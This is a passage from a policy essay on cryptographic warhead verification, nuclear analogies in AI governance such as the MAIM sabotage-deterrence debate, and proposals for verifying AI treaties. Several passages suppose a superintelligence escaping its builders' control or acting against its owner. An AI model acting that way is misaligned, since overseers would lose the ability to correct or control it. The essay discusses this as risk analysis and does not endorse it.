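New START's inspectors counted the casings on a missile without checking what was in them. That works for deployed weapons, because missiles are hard to hide and a state has little reason to load them with dummies, but it would not work for short-range weapons and weapons in storage. Each country had more than 4,000 of these, according to *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014), a release from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. If a treaty required both sides to dismantle some of them, a cheating state could hand over fakes and keep the real warheads.

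An inspector could catch a fake by measuring how radiation passes through it, but the same measurement of a real warhead would reveal its shape and materials. Since the 1990s, national laboratories have tried to prevent this with "information barriers", machines that measure the warhead, analyse the data internally and show the inspector only a green or a red light. Both sides have to trust the machine, because the host (the state that owns the warhead) could hide a circuit that turns the light green for a fake, and the inspector's side could hide one that leaks the measurements.

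In a workshop paper published in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the Princeton team described how hard it is to find tampering in inspection equipment. A saboteur can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, which no test at the time could reliably detect. The inspector usually can't take the machine apart afterwards, because it has processed secret data.

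The two sides must also agree on what counts as a warhead. They can check each object for a few attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the host knows which fakes will pass. Or they can compare each object with a warhead they know to be real, called the template or reference warhead. The Princeton team chose comparison because it is harder to fool.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A proof usually shows why a statement is true. For example, a mathematician can prove that a large number is not prime by writing down its factors, but this also reveals them. In the 1980s computer scientists invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the first paper on the idea by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explained that such proofs depend on interaction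 and randomness. The person checking the claim asks unpredictable questions, and only someone whose claim is true can keep answering them correctly.

The team illustrated this with marbles. Alice has two cups that each hold the same number of marbles, at most 100, and wants to prove to Bob that they match without telling him the number. If the number is 30, she prepares two buckets with 70 marbles each, and Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He would have counted 100 whatever the number was, so he learns nothing about it.

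If the cups held 30 and 40 marbles, Alice could prepare buckets of 70 and 60 and hope that Bob paired them the way she needed. Half the time he would pair them the other way and count 90 and 110.

### The protocol step by step

In a warhead inspection, neutrons replace the marbles. The host places the warhead between a neutron source and an array of detectors, and the neutrons that get through form an image, much like an X-ray. The host has secretly preloaded the detectors with the negative of that image, so a detector behind a thick part of the warhead starts with a high count. If the warhead matches the negative, the preloaded and new counts add up to the same total in every detector, equal to what an unloaded detector would count with no warhead in the beam.

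In their first paper, Glaser and colleagues assumed a hypothetical detector that started from a random number and kept only part of its count. In a later paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston turned to bubble detectors, which need no electronics. These are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays there until someone counts it.

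Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would go:

1. The two sides agree on a target count and a statistical test. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example from a missile on active duty.
2. The host makes neutron images of other warheads of the same type, from many angles, and works out the negatives.
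3. With no inspector present, the host preloads one set of detectors for each object, including the reference warhead.
4. The inspector names an angle and a neutron energy, then decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object.
5. The host exposes the objects to the neutrons, while each side measures the strength of the beam with its own instrument.
6. Both sides count the bubbles and apply the test. The inspector then picks some detectors to check. Pressure turns their bubbles back into droplets, and a fresh exposure shows whether they work properly.

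The inspector can handle the detectors after a successful test because they contain only the target count, which both sides knew in advance. This is the method's main practical advantage over an information barrier.

### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example with a single detector, the two sides agree on a target of 5,000 counts. A true warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 2,000, so the host preloads 3,000. A fake adds 2,300 and brings the total to 5,300.

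Neutron counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count. For an expected count of 5,000, that is about 71, so the fake's count, which is 300 too high, is about 4.2 standard deviations above the target. A true warhead would miss the target by at least that much about once in 45,000 measurements.

The preload has to vary by chance as well. If the host always loaded exactly 3,000 counts, only the 2,000 counts from the warhead would vary, with a standard deviation of about 45. An inspector who saw many results could calculate the secret 2,000 from that figure. When the host loads the detector with neutrons, the preload varies randomly, and the total has a standard deviation of about 71 whatever the warhead contributes.

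A host could prepare a preload of 2,700 for the fake, so that its total also reaches 5,000. But the inspector decides which preload goes with which object. If the inspector swaps them, which happens half the time, the fake gives 5,300 and the true warhead 4,700, and both fail. If the test always detects a swap, the host's chance of passing five rounds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, so the inspector has about a 97 percent chance of catching the fake.

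The inspector needs fewer rounds when there are more objects. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, considered 25 objects and one reference warhead. A host who hides a single fake among the 25 escapes detection only if the one matching negative, out of 26, is paired with it, so the inspector catches the fake 96 percent of the time in one round. A mismatched negative also leaves part of the image visible, so a cheating host would reveal secrets that an honest host would not.

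### Experiments with stand-ins for warheads

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. They used seven bubble detectors and added up ten exposures of about four minutes each to reach a target of about 1,200 bubbles. The correct arrangement of cubes passed easily. The test rejected three fakes with near certainty: a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A true object would give a result at least as unusual as this fake's about 1.3 percent of the time, so an inspector who wanted to avoid false accusations might have let the fake pass.

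Higher counts would help with such cases but take longer. The workshop paper in INMM's volume simulated a standard non-nuclear test object with 7 percent of its tungsten replaced by lead. Inspectors would need as many as 32,000 counts to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the swap.

A more basic problem is that fast neutrons pass through different weapon materials in much the same way. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) pointed out that the original Princeton method cannot by itself tell a weapon material from a well-chosen substitute. Their method, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses high-energy photons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. A foil of secret composition behind the warhead disguises the result.

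The team tested the method on model warheads made from depleted uranium and plastic. The signal differed from the original by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations when they replaced all the uranium with lead, and by 4.6 when they replaced half. A genuine object remeasured the next day differed by 1.7, below their alarm threshold of three. Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are much thicker, and the team estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need 15 minutes to five hours for each view of a warhead. The method is also not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the disguised signal and might infer something from it.

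In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) cut the time to about five minutes by using slower neutrons, with molybdenum and tungsten standing in for two plutonium isotopes. They also built a box that looked the same as the genuine cylinder from the front, and told the two apart by rotating both 45 and 90 degrees. But the explosive in a real warhead would block most slow neutrons, so the host would first have to remove the plutonium core.

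None of these experiments used a real warhead or weapons-grade material, which university researchers can't normally get. They show that the physics works on simple objects, but only a weapons laboratory could test whether the method works on a real warhead without revealing its design.

### Objections from a weapons laboratory

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to design American nuclear weapons, reviewed the 2014 article. Their main concern in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* was the reference warhead. The protocol shows only that objects match, so a set of empty containers would pass. The inspector therefore needs to be certain that at least one warhead is real.

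Taking the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile makes cheating difficult, since a state would have to put dummies on a large share of its missiles to have much chance of fooling the inspector. But both sides would then have to guard that warhead between inspections so that nobody could swap it. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes an alternative in which the inspector measures a large group of objects that includes some from deployed missiles. If all of them match and at least one is real, they are all real. This would avoid guarding one warhead for years, though inspectors would still have to follow the chosen warheads from the missile to the test.

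Accidents also worried Marleau and colleagues. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the inspector the host's preload, a negative image of a secret weapon. Even a slight misalignment could reveal edges, and tiny errors could add up over many inspections. In a talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) suggested photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host would check the detectors in private and release them only if they showed nothing secret, and the inspector would then compare them with the photographs. This protects an honest host from a leak, but if the host refuses to release the detectors, the inspector cannot tell an accident from a fake.

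Repeating a test takes longer with warheads than with computers, which can do it thousands of times. Marleau and colleagues expected each warhead measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours. They also noted that zero-knowledge proofs convince only the person who makes the random choices, since anyone else might suspect that the two sides had staged the proof. This is often desirable in cryptography, but in arms control other countries may want evidence too.

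The reviewers liked the inspector's late choice, which they thought could improve inspections with other kinds of detectors. They considered the preloaded negative closer to ordinary template comparison than to a true zero-knowledge proof. Even on this view, cryptography contributed two things that decades of work on information barriers had not: an active role for the inspector in the measurement, and a strict requirement that even the random noise carry no information.

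### Why no state has adopted it

No state is known to have adopted the method, and no treaty in force requires anyone to confirm that a warhead is real. Vavrek and colleagues wrote that weapons laboratories would first have to assess any such protocol, and that governments would have to want deep cuts in their arsenals. It may be a long time before negotiators need the method, as it was with the seismologists' network before the 1990s.

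Yan Jie, from the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, worked with Glaser at Princeton on *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, a review of inspection methods. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method that needs no reference warhead. Neutrons from the inspected object pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, some of which the host has filled in a secret pattern. A neural network then uses the scrambled result to determine whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction. The team, at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, trained and tested the network only on simulations.

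In those simulations, the network also accepted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's. Lyu and colleagues took this as a sign that the network doesn't depend on secret design details. But a state with uranium to spare could then hand over the pieces and keep its warheads. Both sides would also have to trust a computer program again, which the Princeton team had tried to avoid. According to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the Chinese team still had to convince its own military that the system wouldn't leak secrets, and then persuade other countries, above all the United States, to use it.

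### How the team met and who paid

The collaboration began at a lunch hosted by David Dobkin, a computer scientist who was then dean of Princeton's faculty. Glaser mentioned wanting to verify a warhead without learning anything about it. As Glaser recalled in the laboratory's 2014 release, Dobkin replied, "We call this a zero-knowledge proof in computer science." Glaser read up on the subject and contacted Barak, who had taught at Princeton. Goldston joined because the project needed a source of neutrons, and his fusion laboratory already had a suitable one. He and Glaser had also taught a class together for three years.

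The project began with small grants. The US State Department gave $100,000, and Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, gave $162,500 that came from the Simons Foundation in Vancouver. Microsoft contributed in kind. The early grants let the team develop the idea far enough to interest the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile, which promised $3.5 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation also helped.

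The work also suited the researchers' careers, since they could take part without giving up a year of normal research or hoping that a ministry would one day reward the effort. The team used unclassified objects, so it could publish openly, first at specialist meetings and then in *Nature*. An article there counts in physics, engineering and computer science, which is rare for work on arms control. Cryptographers got new problems to work on, and a group led by other researchers presented a formal theory of physical zero-knowledge proofs at a leading cryptography conference the same year as the *Nature* article. Sébastien Philippe, a graduate student, became lead author of the 2016 experiment. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* (2016) adds that *Foreign Policy* magazine had named the three original authors among its leading global thinkers of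 2014.

The 2014 protocol involved cryptography and no machine learning. Barak was not an AI researcher when he helped design it, though he later became a Harvard professor and joined OpenAI, where he works on AI safety. The case is therefore good evidence that computer scientists can work with arms control experts, but weaker evidence that the people who build AI models can. Cryptographers can state exactly what a proof guarantees and calculate a cheater's chance of success, as long as the physical assumptions hold. The warhead protocol also tests only whether two objects match. Researchers have since proposed cryptographic checks on AI chips and training, some of which would test similarly narrow claims, such as whether a developer ran the program it declared. A matching test could not establish that a model is safe, because nobody has a reference model that is known to be safe, and a perfect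 match between two models would not show how either will behave.

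## How AI writers use nuclear deterrence and how nuclear specialists respond

Glaser, Barak and Goldston worked together directly, but much of the contact between the two fields happens through publications. A writer on AI borrows an idea from nuclear history, a nuclear specialist objects in a magazine or a think-tank report, and the two may never meet. Such borrowing is now common in American politics. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nonproliferation, notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

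### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Scholars also draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two journal databases, a preprint site and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists for more. Works qualified if they were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. Hatz excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

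The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- Early governance of a new technology. Several works study the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and that an AI proposal with the same effect would fail too.
- International security and strategy. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner.
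- International institutions and agreements. Many works consider an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and most of them stress how badly the model fits.
- Safety regulation within a country. These works look at nuclear power plants for ideas about inspection, liability and the reporting of accidents.

Hatz concludes that nuclear history can help even where the technologies differ. Writers can draw on it for a vocabulary of strategic rivalry and for lessons about what is likely to fail, sometimes precisely because AI is different. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy. This is a good answer to critics who think listing differences is enough to dismiss a comparison. But the selection of writers favoured this conclusion, because anyone who looked at the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend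 would not have qualified.

Hatz did not record the authors' professions. The review cites both Edward Geist, a RAND scholar who writes on nuclear deterrence, and people who work on AI safety, so both fields contributed, but in unknown proportions. Looking up who wrote each of the 43 works would show whether AI writers mostly learn nuclear history from nuclear specialists or from one another.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

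The most debated borrowing comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other if each can still destroy the other after being hit first. The ability to hit back is called a second-strike capability. Their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, runs as follows:

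1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone.
3. Rivals could accept neither outcome, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded.
4. They could do this fairly easily. Advanced AI needs huge data centres that missiles can destroy and hackers can enter, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally.
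5. Governments that understand this will not make a bid for dominance in the first place.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if AI research became only ten times faster than it is today, a decade of progress would take a year.

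The sabotage they describe follows an escalation ladder. A government would start by spying and then secretly spoil a training run, for example by corrupting its data. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To keep the arrangement stable, they want rivals to discuss this ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want rivals to reach understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

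### Objections and replies

Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies mainly on the threat of sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds. Three defence analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that this would deter anyone, because a state would lose its project whether it gave the project up or a rival sabotaged it. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja quote this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

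An invented example shows how much the objection matters. Suppose a state's project costs 10 units, success is worth 100, and a rival has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. Racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average and not racing is worth nothing, so the state races. To deter it, the rival must either be able to stop the project more than 90 percent of the time or threaten a penalty beyond the loss of the project. An extra penalty of 15 whenever sabotage succeeds would reduce the average value of racing to −2. But such penalties come from the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

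Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. They argue that threats would force a determined rival to spend money on protection, push it towards less risky methods and reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the original paper's, which was that MAIM produces a stalemate.

Detection is a harder problem. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Research is spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency can report it. If China stockpiled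 chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Each side would know the other could make this mistake, which gives both a reason to strike early. Spying to prevent such mistakes could make things worse, because the spies could also steal the technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the race itself. They argue that rivals will spy on and fear each other anyway, and that agreed inspections would at least reduce the guesswork. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make Chinese laboratories easier to see into. But a government that has planned sabotage and told its rivals so is probably more likely to act on a false alarm than one that hasn't.

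Several of the objections came from people who work on AI policy or safety rather than from nuclear specialists. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, listed unclear red lines, poor visibility and difficult attribution among the conditions that separate AI from nuclear weapons. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wrote that any such scheme assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. Abecassis thought a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.

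Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that a threat need not be precise. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid to test what would trigger one. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company that hands over its research to AI systems is likely to do so gradually, inside its own buildings. Its managers might themselves disagree about when people stopped being in charge.

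The reply to the attribution problem is that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A government that expects someone to wreck its project may give it up even if it doesn't know who would wreck it. That holds for the decision to start a project, but not for what happens after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government whose training run failed for ordinary reasons might therefore suspect sabotage and blame the wrong country. Secrecy also defeats one of the ladder's purposes, because an attack can't warn a victim who mistakes it for a software fault.

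The RAND analysts feared that a state acting on poor intelligence would attack too soon, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider the bid for dominance coercive and sabotage self-defence. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The bombing of June 2025 destroyed equipment, but it also ended inspections at the damaged sites, so the outside world lost much of its knowledge of what was left. MAIM depends on such knowledge. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, explains that between two nuclear powers MAIM's prediction holds only if China is willing to attack American projects and Washington then backs down rather than risk a world war.

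### A different lesson from the Cold War

Two of the RAND critics went on to propose alternatives that also drew on nuclear strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

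This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Cold War strategists' arguments could support either view, because they distinguished between defending missiles and defending cities. Most strategists thought that protecting missiles in hardened silos made war less likely, since an attacker would gain nothing by shooting first. But many thought that missile defences for cities made war more likely, as American physicists had argued at Pugwash. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a fortified data centre like a missile defence, while under a strategy of resilience it is more like a silo. The better comparison depends on whether the data centre supports the country's ordinary economy and defences or a bid to overpower everyone else, and the same building could do both. An AI researcher could say how quickly its operators could switch between these uses, which nuclear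 specialists could not learn from their own literature.

### Submarines, mobile missiles and the motive for sabotage

MAIM's first step assumes that superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear forces. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani questioned this assumption in *Foreign Affairs* and in a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani worked on technology competition with China at the White House. Neither is a weapons scientist, but they rely on technical work by weapons experts.

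They think submarines would be the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. The defender could respond by jamming or by playing recorded submarine sounds underwater. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

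Missiles on trucks, which Russia and China use, look like a better target for AI. American satellites and other sensors probably collect more data than analysts can study, and pictures of the launchers are easy to get because China shows them in parades. Software could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb. But a state could counter this cheaply, and without advanced AI of its own, by putting nets over roads, deploying dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster.

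The attacker's main problem is that it has to find all its targets at once. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. No one could rehearse the attack on the real targets, and a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a computer system's report of where every target was.

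If they are right, much of the motive for MAIM disappears, because a government that expects to keep its nuclear deterrent can lose the AI race and still refuse demands that threaten its survival. It therefore has less reason to bomb a data centre. Winter-Levy points to North Korea, which the United States and South Korea struggle to coerce even though their combined economies are about a thousand times larger. A government might still attack if it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail, so Lalwani wants officials to be careful when they talk about racing towards a wonder weapon.

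### What Panda says AI writers get wrong

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote a background paper for a Washington roundtable in February 2026. The paper appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) and draws partly on Rehman's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a longer treatment of such comparisons published by the Modern War Institute.

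Panda warns against waiting for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima. The world learned of the atomic bomb when it destroyed a city, but a decisive AI system might appear without anyone outside its laboratory noticing. Even the bomb's spread was hard to recognise. American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about what they meant, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb. This counts against MAIM's assumption that rivals will know when to act. Panda also thinks there may be no single decisive moment, because AI could change war and politics gradually, as electricity and aviation did. Panda calls this one of the strongest reasons not to overlearn the lessons of the 1940s.

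Panda thinks AI writers also tend to focus on the technology. Misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations contributed as much to the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis as nuclear weapons did. An AI system that works exactly as intended could still contribute to a disaster if officials deploy it in a hurry.

Later in 2026, Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who also works on nuclear policy at Carnegie, discussed the comparison in *Foreign Affairs*. One of their objections, which Gibbons quotes, is that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general and improvable capability. Unlike a government, which keeps its bombs, an AI company sells access to its model to millions of people, and most of the harm would come from what some of them do with it. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026), they added that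 governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks, as they believe it was with nuclear weapons.

Panda does not want AI writers to drop the comparison altogether. In the essay with McKeon, Panda singles out verification as a subject on which nuclear experience offers useful guidance. The main lesson is that the biggest obstacles to verification have been political rather than technical.

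### What AI researchers say nuclear specialists miss

AI researchers, in turn, complain that nuclear specialists treat AI as a technology that improves at a normal pace. The reassuring forecasts about submarines assume that defenders have years to build decoys and quieter engines. Hendrycks and colleagues ask what happens if a rival makes ten years of progress in one. A navy that takes a decade to design a submarine could not respond in time. Winter-Levy accepts this point and says what matters is whether AI progress outpaces the other side's ability to adapt. The most dangerous advance may be in software that analyses existing satellite data, because a rival would see no new sensors or interceptors to warn it.

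The complaint about generality is at least as strong. A nuclear specialist can assess how AI would affect submarines, trucks and bunkers one at a time, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", including weapons that nobody has thought of. They mention a "transparent ocean", in which a new detection method reveals every submarine. The calculation for ten submarines assumed independent chances, but one such discovery could expose the whole fleet, much as one error in copied software could have disabled all of SDI's satellites. The discovery may be physically impossible, but specialists cannot determine that from their knowledge of today's sensors.

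Nuclear strategy also offers little guidance on a weapon that might act against its owner. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of more than 10 percent of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its builder's allies and enemies alike, so Cold War alliances are a poor guide to who would support whom.

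Part of the AI side's evidence for very fast progress is that leading companies are planning for it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states "cannot base their national security on the hope" that the companies are wrong. This is a persuasive reason to prepare but a much weaker reason for sabotage, because the same uncertainty means that a government might start a war over a project that was going to fail. Winter-Levy also doubts that armed forces would adopt a breakthrough as fast as a laboratory produced it, because they would have to test it, rewrite their plans and convince a leader to risk the country on it.

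Some writers outside the laboratories question whether nuclear deterrence will survive advances in AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025) asked in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* whether human-level AI would break deterrence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that a large enough lead in AI capabilities could do so.

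Nuclear specialists may underestimate AI partly because they seldom use it. *One Nuclear Policy Thinker's Approach to AI Use* recounts that Panda left a December 2026 gathering of nuclear policy leaders with the impression that most were not yet using AI deeply. This is one person's view of one meeting, though Panda considered the group broadly representative and had no reason to make the field look bad. AI companies could help by publishing more of what they know. An OpenAI paper on international security identifies technical uncertainties that developers need to resolve before policymakers can prepare, and calls for research across disciplines.

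### When the analogy starts a conversation

Comparisons seem to bring the fields together when they make claims that specialists can dispute. MAIM is a good example because it specified who would attack what, in which order and why. Within about a year, defence analysts had responded, its authors had replied, and two of the critics had published their own strategies. Arnold's critique and the reply to it both appeared in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Perry World House and RAND went further by commissioning papers on the AI race from experts in AI, international relations and national security for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

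The "Manhattan Project" analogy is much less useful, because it supplies a conclusion (one government, one secret programme, as much money as it takes) before anyone has asked whether the situations match. AI writers and nuclear specialists largely agree that they don't match. Participants at the Washington roundtable objected that the American government is not the main builder of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a government crash programme, because China could see it from space and would not wait for it to succeed.

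The MAIM paper sometimes uses the comparison in this second way. It sets MAIM beside mutual assured destruction in a diagram, labels both stable, and draws advice from the ABM Treaty. When critics asked whether the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work also hold for AI, Hendrycks and Khoja called the parallel "pedagogical" and said most such criticism was unhelpful. They can base their case on AI's own features, but then they can't also cite the long peace between nuclear powers as evidence that MAIM would be stable.

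A nuclear colleague could also have told them that mutual assured destruction is disputed. Many academics hold that once both sides can retaliate, further advantage is pointless. But the US government has long planned to destroy as many enemy weapons as it can, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI system that could find 90 percent of a rival's missiles would be extremely valuable, though those academics would consider it nearly useless. An AI writer who knows only the best-known theory of deterrence could therefore misjudge what Washington would do with such a system.

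## Research on verifying limits on AI

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on inspections that can distinguish a dangerous AI project from an ordinary chatbot service. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been working out how one country could check another's AI industry, and this is now where arms control and AI research overlap most. In one of the first studies, published in 2023, Baker concluded that with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors had already managed. The preparation would include ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

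Two much longer reports followed in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six "layers" of checks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

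### How inspectors could check a data centre

Both reports concentrate on AI chips, because governments can count and guard these physical objects more easily than data or algorithms. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into four tasks: confirming that a declared training run happened as described, that the model meets the agreed rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centres are hidden. A cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation in a known data centre but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden one, a cheat could use a hidden data centre and face only a 40 percent chance of being caught.

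A chip inventory helps to detect hidden data centres. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a treaty organisation could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later send inspectors to check that it is where its owner says. The inventory would miss chips sold before the records began and any made in a secret factory.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a known data centre have been doing. One method that Baker and colleagues examine works roughly like this:

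1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights, with the code and data used since the last one. It keeps these secret but gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of each, so that it cannot alter them later.
2. The inspectors pick a few intervals between snapshots at random.
3. A small cluster of computers that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals. If the results match the next snapshots, the developer very probably did the work it declared.
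4. Power meters and other sensors show roughly how much computing the whole data centre did, and the inspectors check that the declared work adds up to that amount.

Several parts of this method don't exist yet, including a cluster that rival governments both trust. The same training step can give slightly different numbers when repeated, and a developer might design code or data that passes a partial check while hiding something else.

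Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could also show what the chips are doing. Alternatively, each chip could sign a tamper-evident log of its work with a secret key built into the hardware. This method, called cryptographic attestation, could leave the smallest margin of error. But both sides would have to trust the manufacturer not to have built a back door into the chip, much as the two sides in a warhead inspection would have to trust an information barrier.

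The other three layers, whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and spying, depend on people. A large training run needs many employees, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues think governments could get some assurance from these methods with little preparation, though how much would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Until researchers make substantial progress on the technical layers, a determined state could probably get around them.

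Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about the technology, even though they deliberately assume difficult conditions. In their scenario, developers can spread a training run over many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and spies and armed forces use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. They still conclude that states could verify rules on computing in data centres within a few years, by installing simple monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides have checked. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They rate detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable, with "very limited" verifiability today and "limited" after five years of effort.

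### Who wrote the two reports

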